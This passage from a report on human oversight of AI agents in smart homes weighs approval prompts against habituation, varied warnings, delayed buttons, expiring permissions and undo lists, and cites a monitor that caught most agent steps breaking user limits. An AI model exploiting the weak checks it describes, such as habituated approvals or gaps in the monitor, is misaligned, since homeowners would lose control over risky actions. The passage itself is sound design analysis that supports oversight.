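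The closest evidence from smart homes is the SmartAuth laboratory study, which tested a single decision before installation. It did not test how people respond after seeing many prompts in a day.

The platform must also work out the effect correctly. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for this detected 89.2% of 120 steps that broke the user's limits, so an owner could not assume that a step was safe because its prompt had no warning. More informative prompts also take longer to read. At the study's median times, answering 40 of them a day would take about 22 minutes, compared with 11 for the shortest version.

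#### Varying the appearance and adding a delay

Anderson and colleagues found that people habituated much less to a warning whose appearance changed. In work by Vance and colleagues, slight changes made people heed warnings 20% more of the time (BYU Marriott School of Business, *Paying Attention to Notifications*, 2018). Varying the appearance of warnings is the best-tested of the five remedies, but it only helps people notice a prompt. Someone who looks closely at "Turn on outlet 3?" still won't know that a heater is plugged into it. Constant changes could also make it harder to recognise a fake prompt.

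Delaying the approval button prevents an instant tap but does not ensure that the person reads the prompt. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people spent longest on the chronological log, yet approved more unsafe requests with it than with the clearer version. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the user and are easy to check, so a delay should at least come with something useful to read. A long delay, for example at the front door in the rain, could also encourage owners to set up a dummy switch.

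#### Permissions that expire

An owner could let an agent adjust the bedroom heater for the next two hours instead of approving every change. This would mean fewer prompts without leaving the permission in place for months. It might also suit the many people in Yan's study who chose "ask" over a permanent "allow" or "never", though the study did not offer a temporary option.

Making a permission expire helps only if renewing it makes somebody check again. Renewing Home Connect's remote-start permission brings a person to the oven, where they can look inside, but people may renew a permission on a phone out of habit, without checking anything.

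#### Undo instead of confirmation

When Claude Code's automatic mode is on, Anthropic lets it edit files within a project without a separate check, because programmers can review and undo the changes with version control, which keeps earlier versions. A home platform could also let an agent take low-risk actions without a separate check, such as controlling lamps and music or making small temperature changes, and show a list of recent actions with a button to reverse each one.

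Researchers who test agents that work on computers often assume that people can repair the agents' mistakes. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a method for deciding when an agent should ask for confirmation, based on the time spent checking and the time spent redoing work. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred it to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. Weighing those times makes sense for a task like filling a shopping basket, but not when a mistake could lead to a fire or a burglary, which can't be undone by spending more time.

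Undo is therefore unsuitable for starting an oven or unlocking a door. Using it instead of prompts for lamps and music can still help with those actions, because it removes mainly harmless prompts. In the 40-prompt example, that kind of reduction doubled the number of dangerous commands caught.
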